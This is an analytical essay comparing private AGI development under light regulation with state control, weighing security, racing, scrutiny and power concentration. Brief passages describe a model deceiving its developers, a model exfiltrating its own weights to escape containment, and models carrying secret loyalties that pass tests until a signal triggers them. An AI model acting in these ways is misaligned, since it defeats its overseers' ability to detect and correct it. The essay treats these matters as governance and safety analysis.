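# Private AGI development under light regulation versus state control: the consequences for safety

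## The two arrangements and what alignment work needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing with each other and with Chinese developers to build the most capable systems. The American government has mostly not intervened. Some people would prefer that a government run the development itself, much as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The choice matters for safety because it affects who works to make these systems reliable, what pressure they work under, and who monitors their work.

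Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. It is hard because developers do not write a model's aims directly. They train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its behaviour scores well, and good behaviour can have more than one explanation. Alignment researchers test models in unusual situations, study their internal workings and change the training when they find something wrong. They are trying to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Power concentration is a different danger, in which a small group gains lasting control over others through privileged access to advanced AI. Alignment does not prevent this, and a system that reliably obeys its owners might help them do it.

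Light regulation leaves ownership and research decisions with companies and mainly requires disclosure, incident reports and audits. Under state control, a government decides what developers train, how people use it and who may know about it, whether or not the government owns the developer. "Private" here means only that the state is not the owner, so it includes companies whose shares trade on the stock market. For example, Zvi, in the AI newsletter *AI #195*, noted Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026.

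### The range of state involvement

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization rarely begins with a seizure. It begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes, and by that standard, Kalash thinks, the nationalization of AI is already under way. Some researchers in AI governance call the process "soft nationalization". On their account a government adds one policy lever after another as its security worries grow, and obtains the influence it wants without buying anybody out. They expect full public ownership only as a last resort, since several of the companies belong to some of the largest corporations in the world and the legal fight would be enormous. Sceptics answer that a sufficiently frightened government would find a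 way through. For a comparison of safety the forecast matters less than the inventory of levers, which looks roughly like this:

| Form of involvement | What the government gains | What the company keeps | An American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Knowledge of large training runs, test results and incidents | All decisions | Defence contractors' duty to report cyber incidents |
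| Licences | Power to refuse a training run or a release | Research direction, staff, ownership | Approval of new drugs by the Food and Drug Administration |
| Equity stakes | A share of returns, plus votes or a veto if the shares carry them | Daily management | General Motors, 2009 |
| Compelled contracts | Delivery of a product on the government's priorities | Its other business | Orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 |
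| Contractor model | Control of the specification, the security rules and usually the result | Hiring and daily management | Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built secret military aircraft |
| Outright ownership | All decisions | Nothing | Conrail, the freight railway formed in 1976 |

The order is only approximate. A licensing agency that can refuse a training run has more power over safety than a treasury holding 5 percent of a company in non-voting shares. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a stake of about that size. Kalash recommends that any such stake be held in a ring-fenced fund with its votes capped or suspended, because a government with money in an AI company has a reason to be lenient about whether to investigate it or hold it liable for harm. An equity stake can therefore make regulation more lenient in practice, even though it looks like a step towards state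 control.

A government can also control how a company's models are used without owning the company. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the Commerce Department used a national-security directive on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it described as about 90 minutes' warning. The government held no shares in Anthropic but still determined who could use two frontier models, though not what Anthropic trained. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models raised a similar question about how far a government can dictate terms when it is also a customer.

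Disclosure duties and audits are clearly light regulation, while the contractor model and state ownership are clearly state control. How to classify the forms in between depends on their terms. A licence that an agency grants to anyone who passes a published test is fairly ordinary regulation, but one that officials can withdraw at will, for secret reasons, gives them close to direct control over the developer.

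### Ownership, number and secrecy

Arguments about AGI often present two arrangements. One is a single national project, formed by merging or replacing a country's competing developers. People usually imagine it as government-owned and classified. The other is a group of private companies competing more or less in public view. The two arrangements differ in who owns the developers, how many there are, and how secret the work is, but each of these can vary separately.

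A state-owned developer and a shareholder-owned one, both facing many competitors, released the weights of their language models in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, let anyone download the weights of its Falcon models, and Meta did the same with Llama 2.

The American nuclear weapons programme went from one developer to two while remaining government-owned and secret. Los Alamos was the government's only laboratory for designing nuclear weapons until 1952, when a second opened at Livermore, partly to give the first some competition.

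Lockheed is the clearest case of secrecy changing while ownership stayed private. It was a private company both when it sold airliners to the public and when its Skunk Works built the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force did not acknowledge until 1988, seven years after the first flight.

The distinction matters because the variables plausibly affect safety in different ways. The number of developers most directly affects racing, which means cutting time or effort spent on safety to stay ahead of a rival. A merger would remove domestic rivals regardless of who owned the merged organization, but it would leave foreign ones. Secrecy determines how much outsiders can check. Ownership affects whose purposes the work serves and who can order it to stop. So someone who says state control would reduce racing may really be arguing for fewer developers, and someone who says it would silence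 critics may be objecting to classification.

In practice, the three variables tend to occur together. Governments classify what they consider militarily decisive, and a secret is easier to keep at one site than at five. Private companies also keep many secrets for commercial reasons, so private development is less open than its defenders sometimes suggest. How closely the variables are linked is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about state control depends on the answer.

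### Five conditions for alignment work

The two arrangements are compared below using five conditions that alignment researchers need regardless of who employs them. These are working criteria, since the field has no agreed list. Readers could reasonably weigh them differently, for example if they care more about theft of model weights than about academic access.

**Time to fix problems before systems are used.** A developer that finds a fault has to work out the cause, change the training and test again, and the new tests may reveal other faults. Its rivals keep working in the meantime, so the time it can take without being overtaken is limited to its lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. The deadline also comes before public release, because companies use their AI systems inside the organisation (internal deployment), and a model that helps to build its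 successor can do damage before any customer has seen it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, argues for slowing the race while models are around the human level, so that companies can test them, check the models' work and improve alignment techniques. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sixty days may or may not be enough, but the proposal suggests that at least one leading developer thinks of the extra time needed in months.

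Alignment researchers need access to the strongest models because some faults appear only in capable systems. A model too weak to notice that it is being tested reveals little about how a model that does notice will behave. Researchers also learn more if they can examine a model's weights or retrain a copy than if they can only send it questions. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, only insiders can reach the models most in need of study.

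**Skilled researchers.** Computing power and access are of little use without people who know what to look for. Much of that knowledge comes from training large models, which few organisations do. Private development and state control would differ in pay, freedom to publish, security clearances and citizenship rules, all of which affect who takes the job.

**Alignment work needs outsiders who can find errors.** External scrutiny is examination of a developer by people it does not employ or command, such as regulators, auditors, rivals, academics and the press. It matters because people inside a project share assumptions, and their managers have reasons to prefer good news. Outsiders need enough information to find a mistake, and someone to tell who can act on it. State control can deprive a project of some of these critics. A government inspector is an outsider at a private company, but she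 becomes an insider if her own department runs the project.

Alignment work needs someone able and willing to stop development. A company's board can halt its own training run but not a competitor's, which makes it less inclined to halt its own. Amodei bases his case for legislation on this limit: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A government can order every developer in its territory to stop, but it may be unwilling to, particularly if it is also the main customer or believes that a foreign rival will continue.

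These conditions can conflict. Letting more outsiders examine the strongest models creates more opportunities to steal the weights. A thief who copied them would have the model, which would shorten the lead that gives researchers time. Tight security protects that lead but also keeps out critics who might find faults in the models. Power concentration needs separate attention, because a project could meet all five conditions and still leave a few people with far too much power.

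### The United States in December 2026

The leading American developers are still privately owned. Their commitments to the federal government, including the White House Accord of September, are voluntary, although some states have passed reporting laws.

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump described the Force's job as coordinating the federal effort to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*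 (2026) says the Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The article's title suggests that the Force is expected to oppose heavy regulation.

The 120-day deadline falls between about 1 and 13 February 2027, depending on when the period began, which is not quite clear. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported the formal adoption of the charter in mid-October, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, dated the start of work to about the same time. The Force has meanwhile told AI companies to report incidents. The Justice Department has created its own task force to be its main contact with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). On 3 December, members of the Force met companies that had signed the Accord (CNA, *US administration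 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The Force does not appear to have published any recommendations yet.

Government ownership of the leading developers has so far only been discussed. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and that Anthropic is staying out. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) takes the strongest position, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The administration's policy looks closer to the contractor model. Also in June, Trump signed a national security memorandum seeking deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies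 and better protection of frontier models from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democratic proposals range from safety standards written by a federal institute to a bank-style charter for AI firms (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026). Before the election, senators of both parties were already negotiating a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants an agency that could also order a pause or a shutdown. These measures are mostly disclosure duties and licences, some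 of them strong, and they would leave development in private hands.

Trump can still veto bills, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin points out. On the current count, a united Democratic party would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. But hearings do not need the president's signature, and from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena company documents and question executives under oath.

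## The case for state control

The measures under discussion in Congress would leave development with the companies. Supporters of state control think that is a mistake. At its strongest, their argument goes like this:

1. AGI will be a decisive security asset. The country that has it first could gain a military advantage that others never make up.
2. Companies cannot defend it against foreign intelligence services that make stealing it their top priority.
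3. Competition stops any one company from waiting while it fixes safety problems, because its rivals would overtake it.
4. No chief executive should command a system with that much power.
5. Only a state can order every developer to halt and enforce the order.

Therefore AGI should be under state control.

The case for state control depends on the claim that AGI is a decisive security asset. If AGI turns out to be dangerous but manageable, like aviation or pharmaceuticals, then inspections and licences are the normal way to regulate it. But that claim is not enough, since governments routinely buy decisive weapons from private firms. The case also requires either the claim about theft or the claim about command.

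The points about competition and halting show only that someone must have the authority to order all the companies to stop, and a licensing agency could have that authority without running anything. The risk of theft justifies state control only if companies would be unable to defend AGI even with the government's help and under legal compulsion. The claim about command supports state control more directly, because whoever holds the system can use it before a regulator notices. But that claim is mainly about the concentration of power, and it would apply just as well to a perfectly aligned AGI.

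The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the government would run or direct the work competently and would stop when it should. If it would not, state control would only shift the danger from private companies to the government.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In the chapter, he mainly predicts that some kind of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. But he also thinks such a project is the only sane option, and his reasons can be judged separately from the prediction.

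He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into what he calls the Project, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. Researchers would not have to become civil servants, but a core team of a few hundred would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials, since the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it even from the vice president. Allied democracies would join. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would return to civilian products, as Boeing did when it went from building bombers to the 707.

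He calls his argument about the chain of command Burkean. The American military could already seize power, but courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries, such as officers refusing illegal orders, prevent it. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

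Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that an executive planning a coup would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. But the same is true of a president or the official in charge of the Project. Officers who refuse illegal orders can check a leader only while the leader needs officers. So the old institutions may be a better check than a company board but still much weaker than they used to be.

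Aschenbrenner argues that a secure lead would give developers time to work on alignment. He imagines a year in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, the alignment tests look ambiguous, and the people in charge must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Rival companies could only "spend some of our lead" in this way if they all agreed to, whereas a merged project could make the decision itself. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow because the situation would change every week. If China had already stolen the weights, the delay would achieve little, since the world would then depend on China's precautions.

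Safety therefore requires security, and he says that security alone is in some sense enough to make the Project necessary. He is less sure about the rest: "I'm not confident that a government project would be competent in dealing with this". He claims only that startups would be worse. Even if the project were competent, its leaders would also have to choose to use its lead for safety, which would depend on how they saw the race with China.

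### The Gladstone findings

Aschenbrenner mostly asserts that the laboratories are insecure. Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, tried to document this in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

During a tour of a large AI data centre in November 2024, one of the operators judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs at the facility, worth about $2 billion, would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The attack would be cheap to prevent, but nobody had taken the steps to do so. The equipment in such centres is another weakness. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors, and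 a single Taiwanese firm makes 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers and have deep access to them.

A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at the leading laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described how the Chinese state pressures such people through relatives at home. A former OpenAI employee described two software flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model and copy its weights. He said that managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

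Outsiders cannot check most of this, because nearly all the witnesses are anonymous and the details of the attacks are blacked out, for understandable reasons. The conclusion that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories rests on the judgement of former officials. The public cases cited are a Google engineer who stole trade secrets, phishing emails to OpenAI staff and a stolen Microsoft encryption key. These show that the spies are interested and capable, but none was a theft of a frontier model's weights.

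Harris and Harris also recommend something more limited than full state control. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project from day to day because AI moves too fast. So the Harrises would leave the technical work with the companies and let investors earn returns from it. Officials would supervise the project at a high level and closely watch only security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Leaders responsible for different parts of the project would have to approve any risky training run. The project would also need to be able to halt if spies got in, controlling the AI systems looked too difficult or oversight began to fail.

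They argue that no security is perfect, so the project must include offensive operations against Chinese AI from the beginning. Many supporters of a safety project might not want this condition, which they admit risks escalation.

### Allies who want different things

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues for state ownership from the opposite concern in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (2026). He worries about the race itself. Governments do not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and an international agency inspects civilian nuclear work. Daalder asks why the people building AI face almost no rules if they believe it is comparably dangerous. He proposes global regulation together with government ownership. He says he has no neat solution, but suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, because the EU has shown that it takes regulation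 seriously.

The nuclear comparison is better evidence that the present treatment of AI is odd than that state ownership would work. Bombs need fissile material and huge, visible factories, which a state can own and count, whereas a model's weights are a file, which is harder to control. Daalder himself notes that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling every month. If so, a government that owned one company would control only one of several sources of the danger.

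In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the American public to take AI companies from their owners without paying for them. He wrote the piece after readers took his earlier column for a bailout proposal, partly because France had paid large sums for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. He sees the matter as one of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. That may be optimistic, because the Act mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

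Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree on little except that private executives should not control this technology. Ackerman objects to the AI industry partly because it is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, whereas Aschenbrenner would put the security state in charge. Ackerman also suspects that some of the warnings about extinction are sales talk ahead of stock market listings, so gaining time for alignment work is not really his goal.

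Altman has come close to endorsing the premise about command. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of a world in which AI companies behave as if they had more power than the government. He was renegotiating a contract with the Pentagon at the time, which gave him a reason to sound deferential. He also hedged, calling the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and saying that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal. OpenAI would still decide for itself which lawful orders to refuse, so it would not really have handed over command.

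These people would not all support the same bill. Aschenbrenner wants to win the race, while Daalder wants to end it. The Harrises want to pay investors, but Ackerman wants to expropriate them. Support for state control in general is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular version, and the versions would treat alignment researchers very differently.

### How theft takes time away from alignment

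Evidence can test the security premise more directly than the others, and the premise matters for alignment because theft of a model's weights removes the lead that gives its developer time to fix faults. Suppose an American developer is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that a new model is deceiving them. They need four months to find the cause and retrain the model. If they still have their lead, they can take the four months and remain five months ahead. If the rival copied the weights last week, it has the same model with the same fault, and it can continue development while the Americans make repairs.

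Harris and Harris point out that the victim of a theft can even fall behind the thief, because the thief has the stolen model, its own discoveries, and the money it would have spent on training. A country with more chips keeps some advantage, since it can run more copies of the model for longer.

The thief may also undo the developer's safety work. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force trying to make the highest level of security available to American AI companies, explains in *Security* (2025) that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training. A careful developer can therefore spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief can then make a version that complies with them.

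Securing the weights protects only part of a developer's lead. The lead also depends on algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to train models better or more cheaply. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, notes that these insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them harder to guard than weights on a central server. Researchers told the Harrises that one such insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

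Security against spies also bears more directly on loss of control. To escape its developer, a model would have to get its weights out of the building, as a spy would, and it would face many of the same barriers. Thiergart does not believe that any containment would hold a superintelligent system forever, but she thinks strong containment could buy time to find something better.

### How secure the developers are

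*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, provides the usual yardstick, a set of five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
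|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best of those agencies, in most operations that they treat as a top priority |

AGI would presumably be a top-priority target, so SL5 is the relevant level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations against such targets, which is not a guarantee.

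No leading developer seems to be close. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay about the models that companies use internally, put them at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures. Both are outside estimates, and the companies do not publish their levels, but the two agree fairly well.

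An expert told the Harrises in early 2025 that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 to 24 months and a massive investment. A company that started that spring would reach it between late 2026 and spring 2027 at the earliest. SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres, because builders have to plan the shielding and the separation of equipment before construction starts.

Companies also have little reason to tighten security quickly. One former OpenAI researcher suggested to the Harrises that executives fully understood the danger but expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, while tighter security could lose them the race. He said he was guessing, but his guess fits the incentives, since strong security slows research and a company that adopts it alone is the only one slowed down.

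The premise that companies cannot defend AGI against a determined state therefore holds for companies acting alone, but much less clearly for companies with government help. The government has knowledge of classified methods of attack, legal powers to vet staff and soldiers to guard buildings, all of which companies lack. It could share most of these without taking over. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, to start working with all the leading laboratories now, whether or not a national project follows. A law requiring SL4 and later SL5 would also stop careful companies from falling behind their American rivals. Such a law would be far more demanding than light regulation, but companies would still decide what to research.

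Government methods may also be poorly suited to the work. Thiergart says American security clearances take too long for the industry, and that dividing information into sealed compartments, as secret programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Many key researchers are not citizens, and replacing them is not realistic. Even the Harrises, who favour a national project, think private background checks can be faster and better than official ones.

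### One target or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, gives reasons why merging the developers could strengthen or weaken security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and possibly fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks would probably be heavier and might begin earlier, before the defences were ready. The project might also be larger than the separate companies combined, and since some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, it could have more of them in total.

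Whether a single project would protect model weights better than several companies depends on how much heavier the attacks on it would be and how closely the companies' risks are linked. To use invented numbers, suppose five companies have equally good models, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A single project would then be safer even if heavier attacks doubled its own risk to 40 percent. But companies buy the same chips, use much of the same software and face the same attackers. In the extreme case, where one flaw opens all five, the chance of a theft is only 20 percent for the five together, and a merger that doubled the risk would make theft more likely. The actual link between the companies' risks is somewhere between these two cases, but nobody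 has measured it.

Forethought reasons that a merger would probably protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a hard target and would want this one more. This would still help, because fewer groups would get hold of dangerous models. But the lead that gives alignment researchers time is mainly the lead over China, and it is doubtful that a merger would do much to protect it. Secrecy would not help much either. Everyone the Harrises consulted agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal it, so China would know about it from the start.

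On balance, Forethought expects that several projects could be secure enough if the government provided or required strong protection. It admits that its authors are not security experts and that this is one way they could be wrong.

### Whose secrets have leaked

AI companies have a poor security record. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and then the source code of Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic launched a restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model. The group used the model but, as far as *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports, did not copy its weights. A Google engineer left the company with more than 500 documents about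 chip designs.

American government agencies have lost secrets on a larger scale. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Officials attributed the theft to China. The files included the forms on which applicants for clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service could use to put pressure on the staff of a secret project. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had passed security vetting, copied a vast number of classified documents and gave them to journalists.

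The closest parallel to stolen weights came in 2016, when a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's own hacking tools. The tools were software, so anyone who copied them could use them. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AGI effort, did not keep its main secret either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy.

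These failures don't show that governments are worse than companies at protecting secrets. Governments have many more secrets to lose, have faced the best spies in the world for decades, and have kept many secrets that the public never hears about. Companies may also have suffered thefts that they never noticed. But the government failures are relevant to the specific claim that the state can do what SL5 requires. The NSA is about as capable a defender as any project could hope for, and it lost both documents and cyberweapons within about three years.

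## The case for private development under light regulation

Supporters of state control and defenders of private development both fear that somebody will gain sole control of AGI. The defenders think a government would make this more likely by merging the companies. Some also argue that companies do better under a few general laws than under officials who direct their work. The two arguments are separate, since someone could want several private developers and still want to regulate them strictly.

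Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the most careful argument against a merger in their Forethought analysis of whether the West should have one AGI project. Their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear and say nobody should be very confident that it would be good. They think the effects on theft and on the race with China could go either way, so their verdict rests mostly on the power a single project would hold.

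They compare one project with several, regardless of who owns them, so their argument also counts against a private monopoly. But they expect any single project to work very closely with the government, so their argument is mainly against the kind of national project Aschenbrenner wants.

### What a merger would remove

Rival developers are among the few able to judge a frontier model, and they gain when a competitor's misconduct comes to light. A merger would remove these rivals by putting their engineers in one organisation. Academics and inspectors could still look for wrongdoing, but few of them have trained a frontier model.

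Forethought worries especially about secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone while working for a particular person or group. For example, the head of a project might have a few engineers train a model that behaves normally and passes its tests but would follow his orders in a constitutional crisis. By then the government might be using the model in the police, the army and the tax office. This is a danger of power concentration even though it looks like an alignment failure, because the model reliably does what one of its developers intended.

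Forethought thinks a secret loyalty in an AI model would probably be easier to hide in a single project, since fewer independent experts could expose it. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because rivals can usually only query each other's models, not inspect the weights or training data. A loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a secret signal might never show up in ordinary use.

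A merger would also reduce outsiders' access to strong AI. Companies competing for customers have to sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. Forethought expects future systems to be so useful that people without them would have very little influence. An opposition party or newspaper with an older model would struggle to resist a government with the latest one. But private companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, sometimes for good reasons. Wide access protects people against a powerful developer, but it also gives criminals better tools.

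The last mechanism is that a single project would be more closely fused with the executive branch. The president and other officials have limited attention, so they could follow one project more closely than five companies. A single project would also get more of the government's money and legal powers. But the government would become less able to judge the project independently, because the project's failures would also be the government's.

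### Why rules may be weaker than rivals

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a government could design a single project to limit these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also require the project to publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson call such checks "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and think a government could abandon them more easily.

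A company with close rivals loses customers if it refuses to sell its best product, so it has a reason to sell whatever its managers intend, without any enforcement. A single project has no rivals and sells its product because a rule requires it. Officials close to the project could waive that rule, and the stronger the project became, the less anyone else could do about it. Forethought has not seen a convincing account of what would concretely stop a project with huge power from ignoring its checks.

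Competition also depends on policy, because antitrust law prevents companies from merging and a government can decline to enforce it. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers anyway. Forethought points out that two developers can survive if AGI revenue is more than double the training cost, since each could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. But two developers would provide a much weaker check than five.

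One company could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to overpower everyone else. This might happen if its AI systems took over most of its research, because each generation could then speed up work on the next. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this and suggest outside oversight of how the leading company trains and uses its models. They also suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

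A government would have to impose these remedies on the most powerful company in the world, which would have strong reasons to resist. When the danger was greatest, private development would therefore depend on the kind of check that Forethought distrusts in a state project. It would still have the advantage that the people enforcing the rules would not also be running the project. Selling model weights to rivals would have another drawback, because spies would have more places to steal them from.

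### Bostrom's shareholders and the dual veto

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI, that people and governments around the world own shares in them, and that the host government set the rules. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this, so part of his practical advice is to resist proposals, such as nationalization, that would move further away from it.

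He illustrates the model with an imaginary American company called AGI Corp, whose shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the one-vote shares. The ten-vote shares could go to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20 percent of the company. The American government could block unsafe products, halt development until the company met certain standards, and insist on vetting staff. It would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force out foreign shareholders.

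Bostrom prefers a shareholder-owned company to a new institution because property law is old and well tested, and because influential shareholders have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. The arrangement would also create what he calls a "dual veto", meaning that a step would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a state project needs only the government's. The board could refuse a president's request for a system to track political opponents, and officials could forbid the release of a model they considered dangerous.

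The company's veto means little if the government can coerce the company. Bostrom himself lists the tools Washington uses on defence contractors: it is usually their main customer, issues their security clearances, places officials in their plants, and can make them put government orders first. Contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. AI companies could try the same, but they employ few people for their size and may be blamed for mass unemployment. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models in June 2026, the company complied within hours. That order only stopped a company from doing something. Forcing one to build something may be harder because its engineers can refuse or resign, though they lose much of that power once AI systems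 do their work.

Bostrom hopes that wide shareholding would deter the government from abusing its power. But shareholders mainly want to protect the value of their shares. They would oppose confiscation, though they might side with the government against a board that refused a lucrative but illegal government contract.

The government's veto also has weaknesses. Officials can only forbid what they know about, and a company can use a model internally without telling anyone. Bostrom also expects AI to advance too fast for ordinary rulemaking, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. These would keep the government informed, but the more closely the two sides worked together, the less independent their vetoes would be. He accepts that much would then depend on the values and competence of the people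 in charge.

Some of his protections against confiscation could hinder an emergency shutdown. He suggests that the company put data centres and copies of its weights in other countries so that Washington could not seize everything, but this would also prevent Washington from switching everything off. He also imagines giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. Those countries could then stop a reckless project, but they could also stop a careful one for their own reasons.

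### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his proposal with projects modelled on three historical ones. He argues against an AI version of the Manhattan Project on the grounds that a company is part of civil society and subject to its laws and publicity, while a national project would belong to the security services. He adds that it would leave out the 95.8 percent of the world's population who are not American.

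He tries to measure this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project in which all Americans had equal influence and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, only slightly more equal. His own example also undermines the comparison, because founders with 1,000 votes per share would make control of the company much more unequal than ownership.

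Bostrom thinks an AI project run jointly by a group of governments, like the European physics laboratory CERN, might be fairer and more acceptable to other great powers. But it would be hard to keep the project's work secret, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN does not have this problem, since a stolen particle physics result harms nobody.

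The closest precedent for his own model is Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium based in Washington that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. An AI version would need a treaty, which could take years, and would have no private shareholders to defend its independence. Some governments might still prefer it, because an official partnership is more dignified than owning shares in a foreign company and the United States would tax AGI Corp's profits.

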